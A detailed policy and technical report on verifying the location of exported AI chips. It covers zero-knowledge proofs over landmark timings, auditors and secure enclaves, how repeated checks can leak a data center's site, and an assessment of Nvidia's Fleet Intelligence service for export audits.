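*Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for a way to use fewer, larger grid squares. STARKs are a type of proof that needs no secret setup. The method stores the distance from each grid corner to the zone's border, negative inside the zone and positive outside, and estimates the distance at points in between from the four nearest corners. The paper compares this with storing a yes or no for each square, using 1,052 overlapping zones in a two-kilometer square of Beijing.

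On a 16 × 16 grid, the distance method gave the right answer for about 61% of test points, compared with about 1% for a yes-or-no method that labelled each square by whichever side covered most of it. An answer counted as right only if it was right for every zone, which explains the very low scores. Verification took about 1.4 times as long. Proving time rose quickly as the grid became finer, so larger squares save substantial proving time in this design.

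An estimated distance can put a point on the wrong side of a border, and Lee and colleagues measured average accuracy rather than a limit on error. The estimate is never wrong by more than about 0.71 of a grid square's width, because the distance to the border can't change by more than the distance moved. An export check could use this limit as a safety margin. On a 10 km grid, the circuit could accept only positions estimated to be more than 7.1 km inside the border. That would still suit the firm in Johor if its building is well away from the strait.

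### Latitude, longitude and rounding

Positions usually come as latitude and longitude. Converting them to a square on a flat map takes sines, cosines and fractions, but a circuit works only with whole numbers. A programmer can multiply the values by a million and round them, but rounding errors build up through a long calculation and may move a position into the next square.

Ordinary computers use floating-point numbers, which store the significant digits and the position of the point separately. Multiplying them involves shifting the digits, rounding the result and handling special cases such as numbers that are too large. A processor does this in hardware, but a zero-knowledge circuit has to express every step as equations, many of which implement comparisons like those for the rectangle.

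*Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs* (Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes circuits that fully follow IEEE 754, the standard for how computers round floating-point numbers. SNARKs are proofs that stay short even for long calculations. In a proof containing 32,768 multiplications in single precision, the smaller of the two common formats, each multiplication took 64 equations, compared with one for whole numbers. The optimized location circuit had 15.9 times fewer equations than a baseline version in single precision, and 12.2 times fewer in the more exact double precision. Single precision can express a Malaysian longitude to within about a meter, so a country check wouldn't need double precision.

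The location circuit assigns a position to a cell in a hexagonal grid that covers the Earth at several levels of detail, so a user can disclose a large cell or a small one. But no single hexagon matches Malaysia. In H3, a public grid made by Uber, cells at one level average about 1,770 square kilometers, and Malaysia's area equals that of nearly 190 such cells. If the firm disclosed its cell at that level, BIS would learn far more than which country the accelerator is in. The firm would have to keep the cell secret and prove that it is on the list of cells covering Malaysia.

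Ernstberger and colleagues also built a test of whether two people are near each other. One person could create the proof in 0.26 seconds, and the other could check about 470 people per second. Those speeds would be ample for checking five thousand chips once a week, but they apply to the proximity test, and a country list would add its own equations.

An export check may be able to avoid floating-point arithmetic. Ootani's corrected circuit treats a small area as flat and uses whole numbers. It has 474 equations, and its error was at most 0.63 meters at a radius of 500 meters. Median proving times were 31 and 83 milliseconds on two desktop machines and under 0.3 seconds on phones, and the proof with its public values took 935 bytes. The flat approximation wouldn't work across a whole country, but the party that signs the position could convert it to whole meters on an agreed map before sealing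 it, so the circuit wouldn't have to process latitudes.

### Who vouches for the position

If the operator reports its own position, the proof doesn't establish where the chip is, as with the sealed coordinates of the Johor warehouse. Ootani shows why better cryptography can't fix this. The target location is public, so anyone can enter its coordinates and produce a valid new proof from anywhere, and nothing added to the statement being proved would show whether the coordinates entered are true.

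The proof therefore depends mostly on the trusted signature on C, and the signer needs grounds for giving it. An inspector could sign a commitment to an address after a visit. Between visits, the only physical evidence about the chip comes from the landmarks, which measure reply times rather than position.

### Proving a fact about sealed timings

Landmarks can sign what they do know. For one landmark and chip 4417, the exchange would run like this:

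1. The landmark sends a challenge, times the chip's signed reply and checks the signature, as in any timing check.
2. It seals the round-trip time t with a fresh random number r, which gives the commitment C. It signs C together with the chip's public key, the challenge and the date.
3. It sends t and r to the operator, and to nobody else.
4. The operator proves to BIS that the time sealed in C is below the limit for that landmark.

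The random number matters even more here than for sealed coordinates, because BIS would need to try only about 50,000 values to cover every whole microsecond between 0 and 50 milliseconds.

For an excluded region X, the time limit is the same one used to place landmarks, T = 2 × d(L, X) / v. Anyone can calculate T from a map beforehand, so the circuit needs no geometry and only has to show that T − t is positive, where t is the chip's reply time. For the Singapore landmark and China, T is 13,000 microseconds at the speed of light in air. If chip 4417 replied in 3,000 microseconds, the difference is 10,000, which fits in 14 binary digits. A chip that took 50,000 microseconds would give −37,000, which wraps around to a number far too large to fit, so the proof fails. For a permitted region P, the distance from the landmark to the edge of P replaces d(L, X).

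Sometimes no single landmark is enough. Suppose the chip is within 700 km of landmark A and 900 km of landmark B, and the excluded region has two parts.

| Excluded part | Nearest distance from A | Nearest distance from B | Which landmark rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 800 km | 600 km | A |
| East | 500 km | 1,000 km | B |

Each disc touches one of the two parts, but the area where the discs overlap touches neither. The circuit would divide X into map cells and check, for each cell, that at least one landmark rules it out. Covering China would take about 1,000 cells with sides of 100 km, which means 3,000 comparisons with three landmarks. At around 15 equations per comparison, the circuit would be about a hundred times the size of Ootani's but still modest.

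Leaving out unfavorable timings doesn't help an operator, because each timing is only an upper bound on distance. Removing one makes the possible area larger and the claim harder to prove.

### When the proof is worth the trouble

With a single landmark, a zero-knowledge proof may be unnecessary, because the landmark already has t and T and could just sign the word "yes". BIS has to trust the landmark's clock either way. For a routine claim that a chip in Johor is outside China, the signed "yes" is probably the better design.

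A zero-knowledge proof is more useful when the choice of landmark would reveal roughly where the chip is. A landmark in Hanoi can clear only chips within about 60 km over a typical connection, so passing its test places the chip near Hanoi. With the proof, the operator can show that one of the approved landmarks signed the timing without showing which one. The circuit then has to check the signature, which can take far more equations than the distance test with common signature methods. To reduce this work, landmarks could use a signature method designed for such circuits.

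Another reason is that A and B may belong to different companies. Neither company could then work out the joint answer without seeing the other's timing, but the operator has both. The operator can also prove a new claim from an old measurement. For example, if the United States added a country to its excluded list, the operator could prove that its chips were outside that country when the measurement was taken, without having any landmark time them again.

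None of this hides the timings from the landmarks that took them. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme intended to do that too. The chip, as prover, first commits to an encryption key. The landmarks send challenges timed to meet at every point where the chip might be. The chip encrypts its real answer at its own position, and for every other point it sends an encrypted dummy that arrives exactly when an answer from that point would. The landmarks therefore record the same pattern wherever the chip is. Afterward, the chip proves in zero knowledge that the one real answer came from inside the permitted region.

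Girish and colleagues prove that the scheme works, but under strict conditions. If neither the chip nor the landmarks use quantum equipment, it is secure only against a cheat acting alone, which reasonably describes one chip whose key nobody has copied. Versions that resist a group of cheats need quantum technology. In some, the landmarks send quantum signals, while in another they send only ordinary messages but the chip has to do quantum computing. The model also assumes perfect clocks and instant calculation, so it doesn't allow for internet delays.

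Its privacy depends on the landmarks following the rules. Dishonest landmarks could together send challenges in only one direction and see whether the chip still passes. If it does, the chip must lie in that direction. Over the internet, the chip's address would be an even easier clue, because a landmark usually needs it to reach the chip.

### What the proof must be tied to

A proof showing only that "a signed time was below 13 milliseconds" would stay true forever and could apply to any chip. The landmark's signature and the proof both have to include the details that tie the claim to a particular chip and date.

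| Tied to the proof | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The chip's public key | One chip left in Johor passes for all five thousand |
| The landmark's challenge | The operator resends a proof from an earlier check |
| The date and time | A proof made before the chip left Malaysia still looks current |
| The region's version, such as the root of its map | The operator proves membership of an outdated region, or one it drew itself |
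| The landmark's identity and assumed signal speed | A Singapore time limit clears a reply to the Hanoi landmark |

If the proof hides the landmark, the circuit has to match the limit to the landmark internally.

Ootani tested what happens when a proof is not tied to the item to unlock, the policy version, the period or the server's challenge. Starting with a valid proof, Ootani changed one of these details at a time. The prototype, which tied its proofs to none of them, accepted the old proof every time. The corrected system rejected it in all four cases.

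A fresh challenge doesn't always prevent one item's proof from being used for another. In another of Ootani's tests, up to 20 items at one location shared a challenge. Every attempt at such reuse succeeded when proofs contained the challenge but not the item's identity, and none succeeded when they contained both. A rack of 72 AI chips is similar, because the chips share a location and a landmark might send them all the same challenge to save time. If the proofs omitted the chips' identities, each honest proof could serve for the other 71 chips, and most of the chips could be moved elsewhere.

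Including these details in the proof takes almost no extra computation. In Ootani's circuit, they added three equations and had no measurable effect on proving time. A server could instead record which challenge it gave to which chip, but then safety depends on its programmers writing the checks correctly. A plausible version that skipped one comparison accepted a proof for one item as a proof for another. Even with the details in the proof, the landmark must issue them correctly, because two chips registered under the same identifier would remain interchangeable.

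Groth16, the type of SNARK that Ootani used, requires a setup in which someone generates secret random numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept the numbers could forge proofs, so the operator must not run the setup alone. STARKs avoid this problem, but their proofs are longer.

### An auditor who reports one bit

An auditor could collect the timings, calculate the discs and tell BIS only whether the claim holds. This needs no new cryptography, and the auditor could handle unusual cases that a fixed circuit can't, such as a landmark that has recently moved.

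*ProLoc* (2024) describes a comparable service for mobile devices. A central system stores the devices' location histories and encounters. A device can later ask the system to prove to a third party that the device was in a given region at a given time. The system finds other devices that met the first device and calculates how far each could have traveled by the fastest available transport. Devices may request proofs only about themselves, a rule that would also suit operators. The third party learns the region, but the central system knows every device's movements.

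A chip auditor would hold the same kind of sensitive record, which a thief could steal or a court could demand. If the auditor deleted the timings after every check, nobody could later review a suspicious "yes". Signed commitments would also help here, because the operator could keep the timings and open a particular commitment if an investigator had grounds to ask.

BIS also has to trust the auditor. IAPS proposes that BIS accredit private auditors to verify chip exports, but no accreditation system exists yet. Under the IAPS plan, chipmakers would run the landmarks, so they would already have the timings and could easily act as auditors. But they would be judging their own customers, and might lose one over a failed check.

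### A secure enclave

An enclave is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner can't read or change the program it runs. Landmarks could encrypt their timings so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The program would calculate the overlap, sign a yes or a no, and erase the timings. BIS could use attestation to confirm which program gave the answer, and the firm could inspect its code beforehand. The program could be ordinary software that uses floating-point numbers, so it would handle complicated borders easily.

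The weakness of this approach is the enclave's hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses enclaves on Nvidia GPUs for a different purpose, testing another country's AI models, and warns that existing chips may not withstand well-resourced states. An operator that hosted the enclave and broke its security could sign a false "yes" for every chip it owns. If a neutral cloud company hosted it, a break would more likely expose the timings than produce false answers, because the company would gain little from lying. A neutral company should therefore host the enclave.

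The enclave and the auditor need the same protections against reuse as a zero-knowledge proof, since an old signed "yes" is as easy to resend as an old proof. All three also fail if a landmark sends false data or someone has copied the chip's key. Yes-or-no answers can still leak information if the verifier asks for many of them.

Only the zero-knowledge proof avoids having to trust anyone between the landmarks and BIS with the answer or the timings. It is worth using when the parties can't agree on an auditor, as BIS and a foreign government might not, but it is hard to justify as a first step when a firm and a regulator both accept the same auditor.

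### Whether anyone has built one for AI chips

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working zero-knowledge location proof for an AI chip. Girish and colleagues mention enforcing export controls as a possible use, for example by proving that a GPU is in a US data center, but their work is theoretical. The circuits in Ernstberger's and Ootani's experiments run on ordinary computers and accept the position they are given without verifying it.

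The closest system tested on GPUs is Alpay and Alpay's certificate for rented machines. It contains the landmarks' reply times, which the verifier uses to draw the discs, so the verifier sees everything that a zero-knowledge version would hide. But the design keeps the few values needed for the location test separate from the much larger stream of timing data about the GPU itself, so a developer could replace those values with signed commitments and leave the rest unchanged.

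TUM (2025), the Munich university where part of Ernstberger's team works, suggests that the floating-point circuits could also verify physical measurement data, which would include reply times. A first prototype, though, would only need to compare one sealed time with one public limit. It is harder to find landmark operators willing to sign commitments and a chip that signs its own timed replies.

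## How repeated checks give the site away

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the site in a single answer, but an operator may have to answer every week for years, and several answers together can reveal a site that no single answer would. The landmarks also have access to the reply times, no matter how little information reaches BIS.

### What each observer learns from one check

Suppose the Singapore landmark times chip 4417 and BIS gets only the result.

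| Observer | What it receives | What that reveals about the site |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark | Reply time, network address and the chip's public key | A disc containing the chip, and where the firm's traffic joins the public internet |
| BIS | A yes or a no, the chip's identity and the date | Whether the chip was in the agreed region |
| Chipmaker | Both of the above, if it runs the landmarks | The disc and the address, which it can match to its sales records |
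| Internet carrier on the route | The addresses and timing of encrypted messages | Roughly how far apart the two ends are |

Under IAPS's plan, the chipmaker would run the landmarks, so it would probably know the most about the site. IAPS rates delay-based checks "Not Invasive", which is fair in that nobody has to enter the building, but the rating doesn't account for what several years of recorded times would reveal.

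Encryption hides the contents of messages but not their timing. In *Location Privacy of Distance Bounding Protocols*, Rasmussen and Čapkun showed that distance-bounding protocols leak location and distance even to someone who only listens. They proposed a more private protocol, but other cryptographers then found an attack on it. In *Location Leakage in Distance Bounding*, Mitrokotsa, Onete and Vaudenay (2013) proved that perfect location privacy is impossible for any protocol that has a beginning or an end, as every practical one does. They also showed that well-chosen settings can protect against a weaker listener, who cannot see where arbitrary devices are.

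### Overlapping discs

Suppose a chip is halfway between two landmarks 300 km apart, roughly the distance from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur. If each landmark gets a reply in 1.7 ms and signals travel at fiber speed, the chip is within 170 km of both. The disc of possible locations around each landmark covers about 91,000 km², but the two discs overlap only in a sliver 40 km wide and 160 km long, about 4,300 km² in area.

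Those connections would be unusually direct. At typical internet speeds, the replies would take 2.25 ms and the overlap would be about 35,000 km², roughly a tenth of Malaysia's area.

An honest firm's building is easier to find than the discs suggest, because an observer who believes the firm is honest can use typical speeds and best-fit estimates, which a verifier can't safely rely on. The 60 km median error on the Nym network came from estimates of this kind.

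Some proposed designs would collect the data needed for this. The unsigned memo describes combining a chip's estimated distances from several landmarks, as do O'Gara and colleagues.

Repeating the measurement removes most of the error caused by congestion, because the landmark can keep the lowest time. If congestion delays each reply independently by 2 ms on average, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common, the average congestion delay left in the lowest of n replies is 2/n ms.

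| Replies | Average delay left | Equivalent distance in fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ms | 200 km |
| 20 (one check) | 0.1 ms | 10 km |
| 1,040 (a year of weekly checks) | 0.002 ms | 0.2 km |

Real congestion is less regular, and the lowest time still includes delays from detours in the cable route and from the chip's signing. But those delays stay fairly constant, so an observer could treat them as a fingerprint. It could rent a server in each data center it suspected and check which server's times resembled the chip's.

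Researchers have used timing in a similar way to distinguish between phone locations. *Hope of Delivery* (2022) measured how long messaging apps took to report that a message had arrived. The delays alone could distinguish between a person's locations and show whether they were at their usual one. *Careless Whisper* (2024) found that the same method could roughly locate phones on three messaging services, for example by telling a phone in the United Arab Emirates from one in Germany.

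### Questions that halve the map

Yes-or-no answers seem safer than times, but they can reveal a site just as precisely if the verifier chooses the questions. BIS could ask whether the chip is in the western half of Malaysia, then divide the remaining half, and so on. Malaysia covers about 330,000 km², so after 15 answers the remaining area would be:

330,000 / 2¹⁵ ≈ 10 km²

Twenty answers would reduce it to 0.3 km², about the size of a large campus.

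The same method works on a sealed reply time. If BIS may choose T in the question "was the time below T?", 16 answers are enough to recover any time up to 50 ms to the nearest microsecond.

Limiting the number of questions per chip wouldn't prevent this. The Malaysian firm has five thousand chips, and if BIS knows that 15 of them share a building, it can ask each of them a different question. A fixed list of regions doesn't fully prevent it either if the regions overlap. Ten circles can divide a map into as many as 92 pieces, and BIS can combine the ten answers to tell which piece the chip is in.

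As long as the answer stays yes, repeating the same question about a region reveals only that the chip is still somewhere in it. How much BIS learns about the site therefore depends much more on the number of different questions than on the number of checks.

### Noise that averages out

An operator might instead report a position with random noise added. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each direction, and each report uses fresh noise, the average of n reports has a standard deviation of:

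σ / √n

With 50 km of noise, averaging 100 reports leaves an uncertainty of about 5 km. One chip reporting weekly would take almost two years to send that many, but the firm's five thousand chips could each report once in a single day. If they are all in one building and each report has its own noise, the average is accurate to about 0.7 km.

### What happened to phone users

Social and dating apps have already tried most of these protections. Many apps show who is nearby but not exactly where, which is close to what a coarse location claim is meant to do. In *Where's Wally?*, Polakis, Argyros and colleagues (2015) placed test accounts at known positions to check how well four services hid their users.

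| Service | Protection | Average number of queries | How closely they located the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Distances rounded to at least half a mile | About 20 | Always within 5 m |
| Swarm | Distances rounded to 30 m, with some randomness | 56 | Half within 9 m, 95% within 16 m |
| Grindr | Distances hidden, but users listed in order of distance | 58 | 67% within 10 m, 98% within 19 m |
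| Skout | Random noise | 1,400 | 37 m on average |

The Facebook attack took about three seconds. The Grindr test began with the target already narrowed to a circle of 600 m radius, so it needed fewer queries than a search of a whole city would.

Polakis and colleagues also proved how many queries such attacks need. If the service reveals only whether the target is within a distance r, the number of queries needed to search a disc of that radius grows with the logarithm of r, as with the halving of Malaysia. If the service adds noise of size σ, the number of queries needed to find the target to within a distance e is at least proportional to σ²/e². Ten times as much noise therefore makes the attack about a hundred times longer but doesn't stop it.

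Many apps still had the problem years later. For *Swipe Left for Identity Theft*, Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues examined 15 dating apps in January 2023 and could find a user's exact or nearly exact location on six. Four of the six revealed it through search filters that showed only whether a person was within a chosen distance. Two of those four, Hinge and Hily, didn't display distances at all.

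The Hornet dating app randomized users' distances and, when users were less than about 50 m apart, their order in search results. Bukhteyev (2024), in *The Illusion of Privacy*, averaged repeated location estimates and found that the mean error fell from 10.9 m with 10 sets of measurements to 4.5 m with 50, close to what the square-root rule predicts. After Hornet changed its system, the estimates were accurate only to within 50 m, and extra measurements no longer improved them.

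The risk is smaller for chips than for phones. The researchers could measure distance from any point by sending the apps false coordinates, whereas a landmark can only measure from its actual location. Distances estimated from internet delays are also off by kilometers rather than meters. The phone studies are therefore good evidence about which protections fail, but not about how precisely anyone could locate a data center.

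The most effective protection was to replace the user's position with a coarser one before calculating anything from it. Polakis and colleagues recommended moving each user to the center of a grid square, and Facebook and Foursquare, which made Swarm, adopted this. If the squares have side δ, an attacker who finds the right square and guesses its center is still off by about 0.38δ on average. Dhondt and colleagues found that apps using a grid or the nearest town center resisted every precise attack they tried.

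A landmark can't do this with a chip because the reply time depends on the chip's real position. The nearest equivalent is to make replies from many possible sites take the same time.

### Geo-indistinguishability

Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, give a formal measure of how much a noisy report reveals. Let K(x)(Z) be the probability that a chip at x produces a report in some set Z. The reporting method is ε-geo-indistinguishable if, for every pair of positions x and x′ and every Z:

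K(x)(Z) ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × K(x′)(Z)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two positions, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Two buildings that are close together must produce any given report with similar probabilities, but the probabilities may differ a lot for buildings that are far apart, so the report can still be useful.

Suppose the Malaysian firm wants any report to be at most twice as likely if the accelerator is in one building as if it is in another 10 km away. It needs e^(10ε) = 2, so ε is about 0.069 per kilometer. For buildings 100 km apart, the same ε allows the likelihoods to differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

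To achieve this, Andrés and colleagues draw the reported point z at random from a distribution that falls off exponentially with distance from the true position:

(ε² / 2π) × e^(−ε × d(x, z))

The average distance between the true and reported points is 2/ε, or about 29 km in this example.

Each new report with fresh noise can double the factor again. Because n reports from the same site guarantee only nε-geo-indistinguishability, the limit on the factor for the two buildings after a year of weekly reports is 2⁵², about 4.5 quadrillion. That is the worst case, but even a simple average of those 52 reports would be accurate to about 3.5 km in each direction, which is enough to distinguish the buildings in most cases.

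*A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces* (Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati, 2013) points out that a user who never moves is the extreme case, because the reports cluster around one point. A data center never moves, so averaging its noisy reports would reveal its approximate location. The obvious remedy is to draw the noise once and report the same false point every time, which leaves nothing to average.

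Reusing the point reveals that the user hasn't moved. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues therefore have the device run a private test of whether the old point is still close enough, and draw new noise only if it isn't. On records of people moving around Beijing, this reduced the average error by up to 40%, or used up the privacy allowance up to 64% more slowly. A data center can simply keep reusing the same point, since the verifier is supposed to know that the chips haven't left. All chips in a building must share the same noise, or the verifier could average their points to estimate where the building is.

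The amount of noise matters too. *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice* (2014) tested three levels of noise on people's movements, and the weakest still allowed very precise identification of the places they often visited. The attack also used the time of each report and the knowledge that the reports came from one person. An export check can't remove those details, because it needs the date and the chip's identity.

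No amount of noise can protect a site that other information already reveals. Andrés and colleagues give the example of someone known to be at an airport. Revealing only the city also reveals the airport if the city has just one. Similarly, naming a country can reveal the site if the country has only one suitable data center.

Noise is also poorly suited to the check itself. A false point 29 km from Johor Bahru could easily be in Singapore or the sea, and BIS would have to trust whoever added the noise. Noise is more useful for publishing approximate maps of data centers than for proving where a chip is.

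### When the answers change

If the firm moves chips from Johor to Penang, the answer to "is it in Malaysia?" stays yes, and BIS doesn't learn of the move. The landmark's operator is likely to notice, because the chips' reply times and probably their addresses will change. But a longer reply time alone could mean that a carrier has rerouted the traffic.

Two short reply times can prove that a chip, or a copy of its key, has moved. Suppose the chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 3 ms one week and to one in Penang in 2 ms the next. At fiber speed, it was within 300 km of Singapore the first week and within 200 km of Penang the second. The landmarks are about 600 km apart, so no single location fits both replies.

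Changes across many chips reveal more about the business. If the reply times of 200 of the firm's chips suddenly change, the landmark's operator learns that the firm probably has a second site and how large it is. Chips with new keys replying from an old address suggest an expansion. If all five thousand chips stop replying during a local power cut, the operator can guess which district they are in, and rounding the times would not hide that.

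Changing the permitted region can expose a site that hasn't moved. Suppose BIS first accepts chips at least 5 km inside Malaysia's border and later requires 10 km. If the firm's answer switches from yes to no, its building must be between 5 and 10 km from the border. The parties should therefore check what someone could learn from the difference between the old and new regions before changing the map.

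### Limiting the questions

Keeping the regions fixed is the easiest defense, and for a claim like "outside China" the verifier gives up very little by doing so. It gives up more when BIS has a good reason to ask something new, such as a tip about a particular town.

A query budget allows a few new questions. If each answer halves the possible area, eight answers would leave about 1,300 km² of Malaysia and nine would leave about 640 km². Halving is a sensible strategy for BIS, but it is also the best case for the firm, because a single yes about one industrial park would give the site away. The budget therefore also needs a minimum region size, which has to apply to the overlaps between regions.

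The budget has to cover the whole site, for the same reason the noise does. Dhondt and colleagues note that people can get around limits on dating apps by opening more accounts, and a verifier with thousands of chips to question could get around a per-chip limit in the same way. With zero-knowledge proofs, the operator can enforce the budget itself because it creates every proof. Once the budget is used up, BIS would have to inspect the site or go without an answer.

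Caching reduces the number of measurements, because the verifier accepts an earlier yes until it expires. With 50 km of fresh noise in each report, a year of hourly reports could reveal a site to within about 0.5 km, compared with 7 km for weekly reports. However, with weekly checks a diverted chip could run for up to a week before the next one. Caching does much less to stop reply times from revealing the site, because the 20 tries in a single check already remove most of the effect of congestion.

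### Using fewer landmarks

One quick reply is enough to show that an accelerator is outside an excluded country, so a check that uses a single landmark avoids the overlap problem. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods* takes this approach by having owners periodically ping the nearest landmark. But the choice of landmark still reveals which one is nearest.

A more distant landmark can be better for privacy. Jakarta is about 900 km from Johor and about 2,700 km from China, so a landmark there could accept replies within 18 ms and still rule out China, even if signals travelled at the speed of light in air. A chip in Johor would take about 14 ms to reply over a typical connection. At fiber speed, that reply places the chip within a disc of radius 1,400 km, compared with 300 km for a 3 ms reply to Singapore, so the disc covers more than 20 times the area. However, the Jakarta check leaves a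 smaller margin for congestion, so more chips at permitted sites would fail it.

If the verifier wants a second landmark under separate control, in case someone hacks the first, it can put both in the same city. Their discs would almost coincide, so the second would reveal very little more about the site.

### Slowing replies and hiding addresses

The firm can also delay its replies. If chip 4417 normally answers Singapore in 3 ms, the firm's network equipment could delay each reply to 12 ms. That increases the disc's radius from 300 to 1,200 km and is still below the 13 ms limit for showing that the chip is outside China. The check remains sound, but only 1 ms is left for congestion, so the chip will fail it more often.

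Near a border, the time limit is too tight for padding. If the verifier raised Hanoi's 1.4 ms limit by 5 ms to allow for it, a smuggler could skip the padding and use the extra time to reach a chip up to 500 km farther away.

Padding is also easy to get wrong:

- Random padding fails because the landmark keeps the lowest time.
- Adding the same 9 ms for every landmark leaves the differences between their times unchanged, and those differences help to locate the chip. All the padded replies need to take the same total time.
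- A landmark could time the messages that open the encrypted connection, or a public router just outside the firm's network, so padding the signed reply alone isn't enough.

The router is a problem because the landmark has the firm's address. An anonymizing network such as Nym would hide the address but make the timing useless. An extra 100 ms of delay adds 10,000 km to the radius, and a disc of that radius covers half the Earth.

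A shared gateway is more practical. The firm's carrier could send replies from many customers through one public address in Kuala Lumpur, which might add only a few milliseconds. The landmark would receive the gateway's address instead of the firm's, and the detour couldn't help a distant chip pass. The carrier would still know which building the replies came from, but it already knows where it installed the firm's line.

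## What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does and reveals

Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service for data centers that use Nvidia's GPUs. A program on each of the customer's servers sends data about the server's GPUs to Nvidia, which shows the results on a dashboard. Nvidia first offered the service as an optional way to keep machines running well. The company now also presents it as a way for customers to show BIS where their chips are, and plans to require some customers to use it.

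### From optional software to a requirement

Reuters (2025) reported on 10 December that Nvidia had built location verification software that could help fight chip smuggling. According to a summary by the trade site TechInformed, the software could estimate which country a chip was in. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately to customers and would offer it as an option. In its statement, Nvidia mentioned only the health, integrity and inventory of a customer's GPUs, and Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate them.

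Nvidia introduced the service that month in a post about power use, overheating and failing parts. The company described the software as opt-in and installed by the customer, and didn't mention export rules. It made the service generally available for free in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Nvidia again promoted efficiency and reliability, along with a daily check that each GPU is genuine and running untampered firmware.

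On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing. The Malaysian firm would be one of these providers. Nvidia also described a new purpose for the service, verifying the identity and location of products for BIS audits.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, so the requirement may not be in force yet. Nvidia also didn't say whether it covers chips already installed or what happens to a firm that refuses, though one possible penalty is losing partner status.

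Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, but doesn't break the figure down by country or model. Megaspeed alone imported more Nvidia processors than that. Most of the 100,000 presumably belong to customers who chose to install the software, which smugglers are unlikely to do.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in the first week of December that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also told the committee's chair that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

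### How it works

Nvidia's public documentation describes most of the process:

1. The operator installs the program, called an agent, on each server and enrolls it with a token from Nvidia's website.
2. The agent reads the GPUs' serial numbers, temperature, power use, workload and errors, along with details of the server and its network.
3. It sends this data over an encrypted connection to a service that Nvidia hosts, as Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page explains.
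4. Once a day, or on request, the agent asks each supported GPU for a signed statement about its identity and firmware. A separate Nvidia service compares the statement with reference values and returns a pass or a fail.
5. The operator can download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature on it, which it could then give to BIS.

The attestation in step 4 uses a fresh challenge. Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a reference page for programmers, lists a field that shows whether the GPU's signed reply matched that challenge, so a reply recorded during an earlier attestation should fail.

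The same page lists each server's city, region, country, latitude and longitude, but doesn't explain where this data comes from. The best account is still from Reuters. According to The Decoder's summary of it, the software infers a server's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based methods.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have published any of the details that a verifier would need to judge this method:

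- how many timing servers there are, and where
- whether the GPU signs the message that they time, or the server's ordinary processor answers
- what signal speed Nvidia assumes
- whether it also looks up the server's internet address in a database

Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 license, so customers can read it to see what data the agent collects. They can also save a sample of the output on their own machine. But the service that turns this data into a location runs on Nvidia's computers, and Nvidia hasn't said it will publish the service's code.

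The system also has a second kind of location, which is easy to confuse with the first. Operators sort their servers into "compute zones", which Nvidia's older *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes as groups of machines in the same data center, state or country. The operator now sets the zone when it enrolls the agent and, according to Nvidia's instructions, can overwrite the label later, so a zone called "Johor" shows only where the operator says the machines are. The version history in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes shows that zones also have a separate location field. An auditor would need to know whether Nvidia measures that location or copies it from the label.

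### Whether a false claim could pass

Fleet Intelligence probably doesn't meet the soundness standard, at least based on what Nvidia has disclosed. Its agent runs on a server the operator controls, and the open license lets anyone modify the agent. The attestation fields cover the GPU's identity, certificates and firmware, but they don't show that an unmodified agent sent the rest of the record.

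The GPU's signed statement also doesn't include a location. The record lists the attestation result next to the latitude and longitude, but passing attestation doesn't confirm the coordinates. If the timed messages are ordinary network replies from the server, a machine in Johor could send them while the genuine GPU signed its statement in Shanghai. Timing the GPU's own signed reply would prevent this. Nvidia may already do this, but it hasn't said so.

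Reuters described an estimate of the country rather than an upper bound on distance. An operator may be able to shift that estimate by delaying some replies. Nvidia has published no error rate for it. Accuracy comparable to other internet-based methods isn't reassuring for servers, since some address databases often put them in the wrong country even when their operators aren't hiding the location. There appears to be no public test in which an outsider tried to fool the system.

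When the service became generally available, it could attest only Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. It could monitor Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell that includes the H100 and H200, but not attest them. If the Malaysian firm's five thousand chips are H100s, Nvidia would be relying on serial numbers reported by software on the firm's own servers. The limit seems to be in the service rather than the chips, because H100s have already signed a landmark's challenges in a prototype.

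Nvidia's signature on the inventory report shows that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody altered it afterward. It doesn't make the locations in the report more accurate, and it may not show that the report is complete, because an operator can filter a report by zone, group, tag or date. If the firm had sold 200 of its chips, it could submit a signed report on the zone with the other 4,800, and every line could be correct. To detect the missing chips, BIS would have to compare the serial numbers with a list of what the firm bought, which Nvidia should be able to help compile from its sales records.

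That comparison depends on correct serial numbers. Version 1.3 fixed a fault that had produced duplicate serial numbers for GPUs in the GB200, a Blackwell product. Version 1.7 added an option to drop machines automatically after they have been offline for a set time, but the inventory reports still list them with their removal dates. Keeping these records is sensible for an audit, because BIS most wants to hear about machines that have disappeared.

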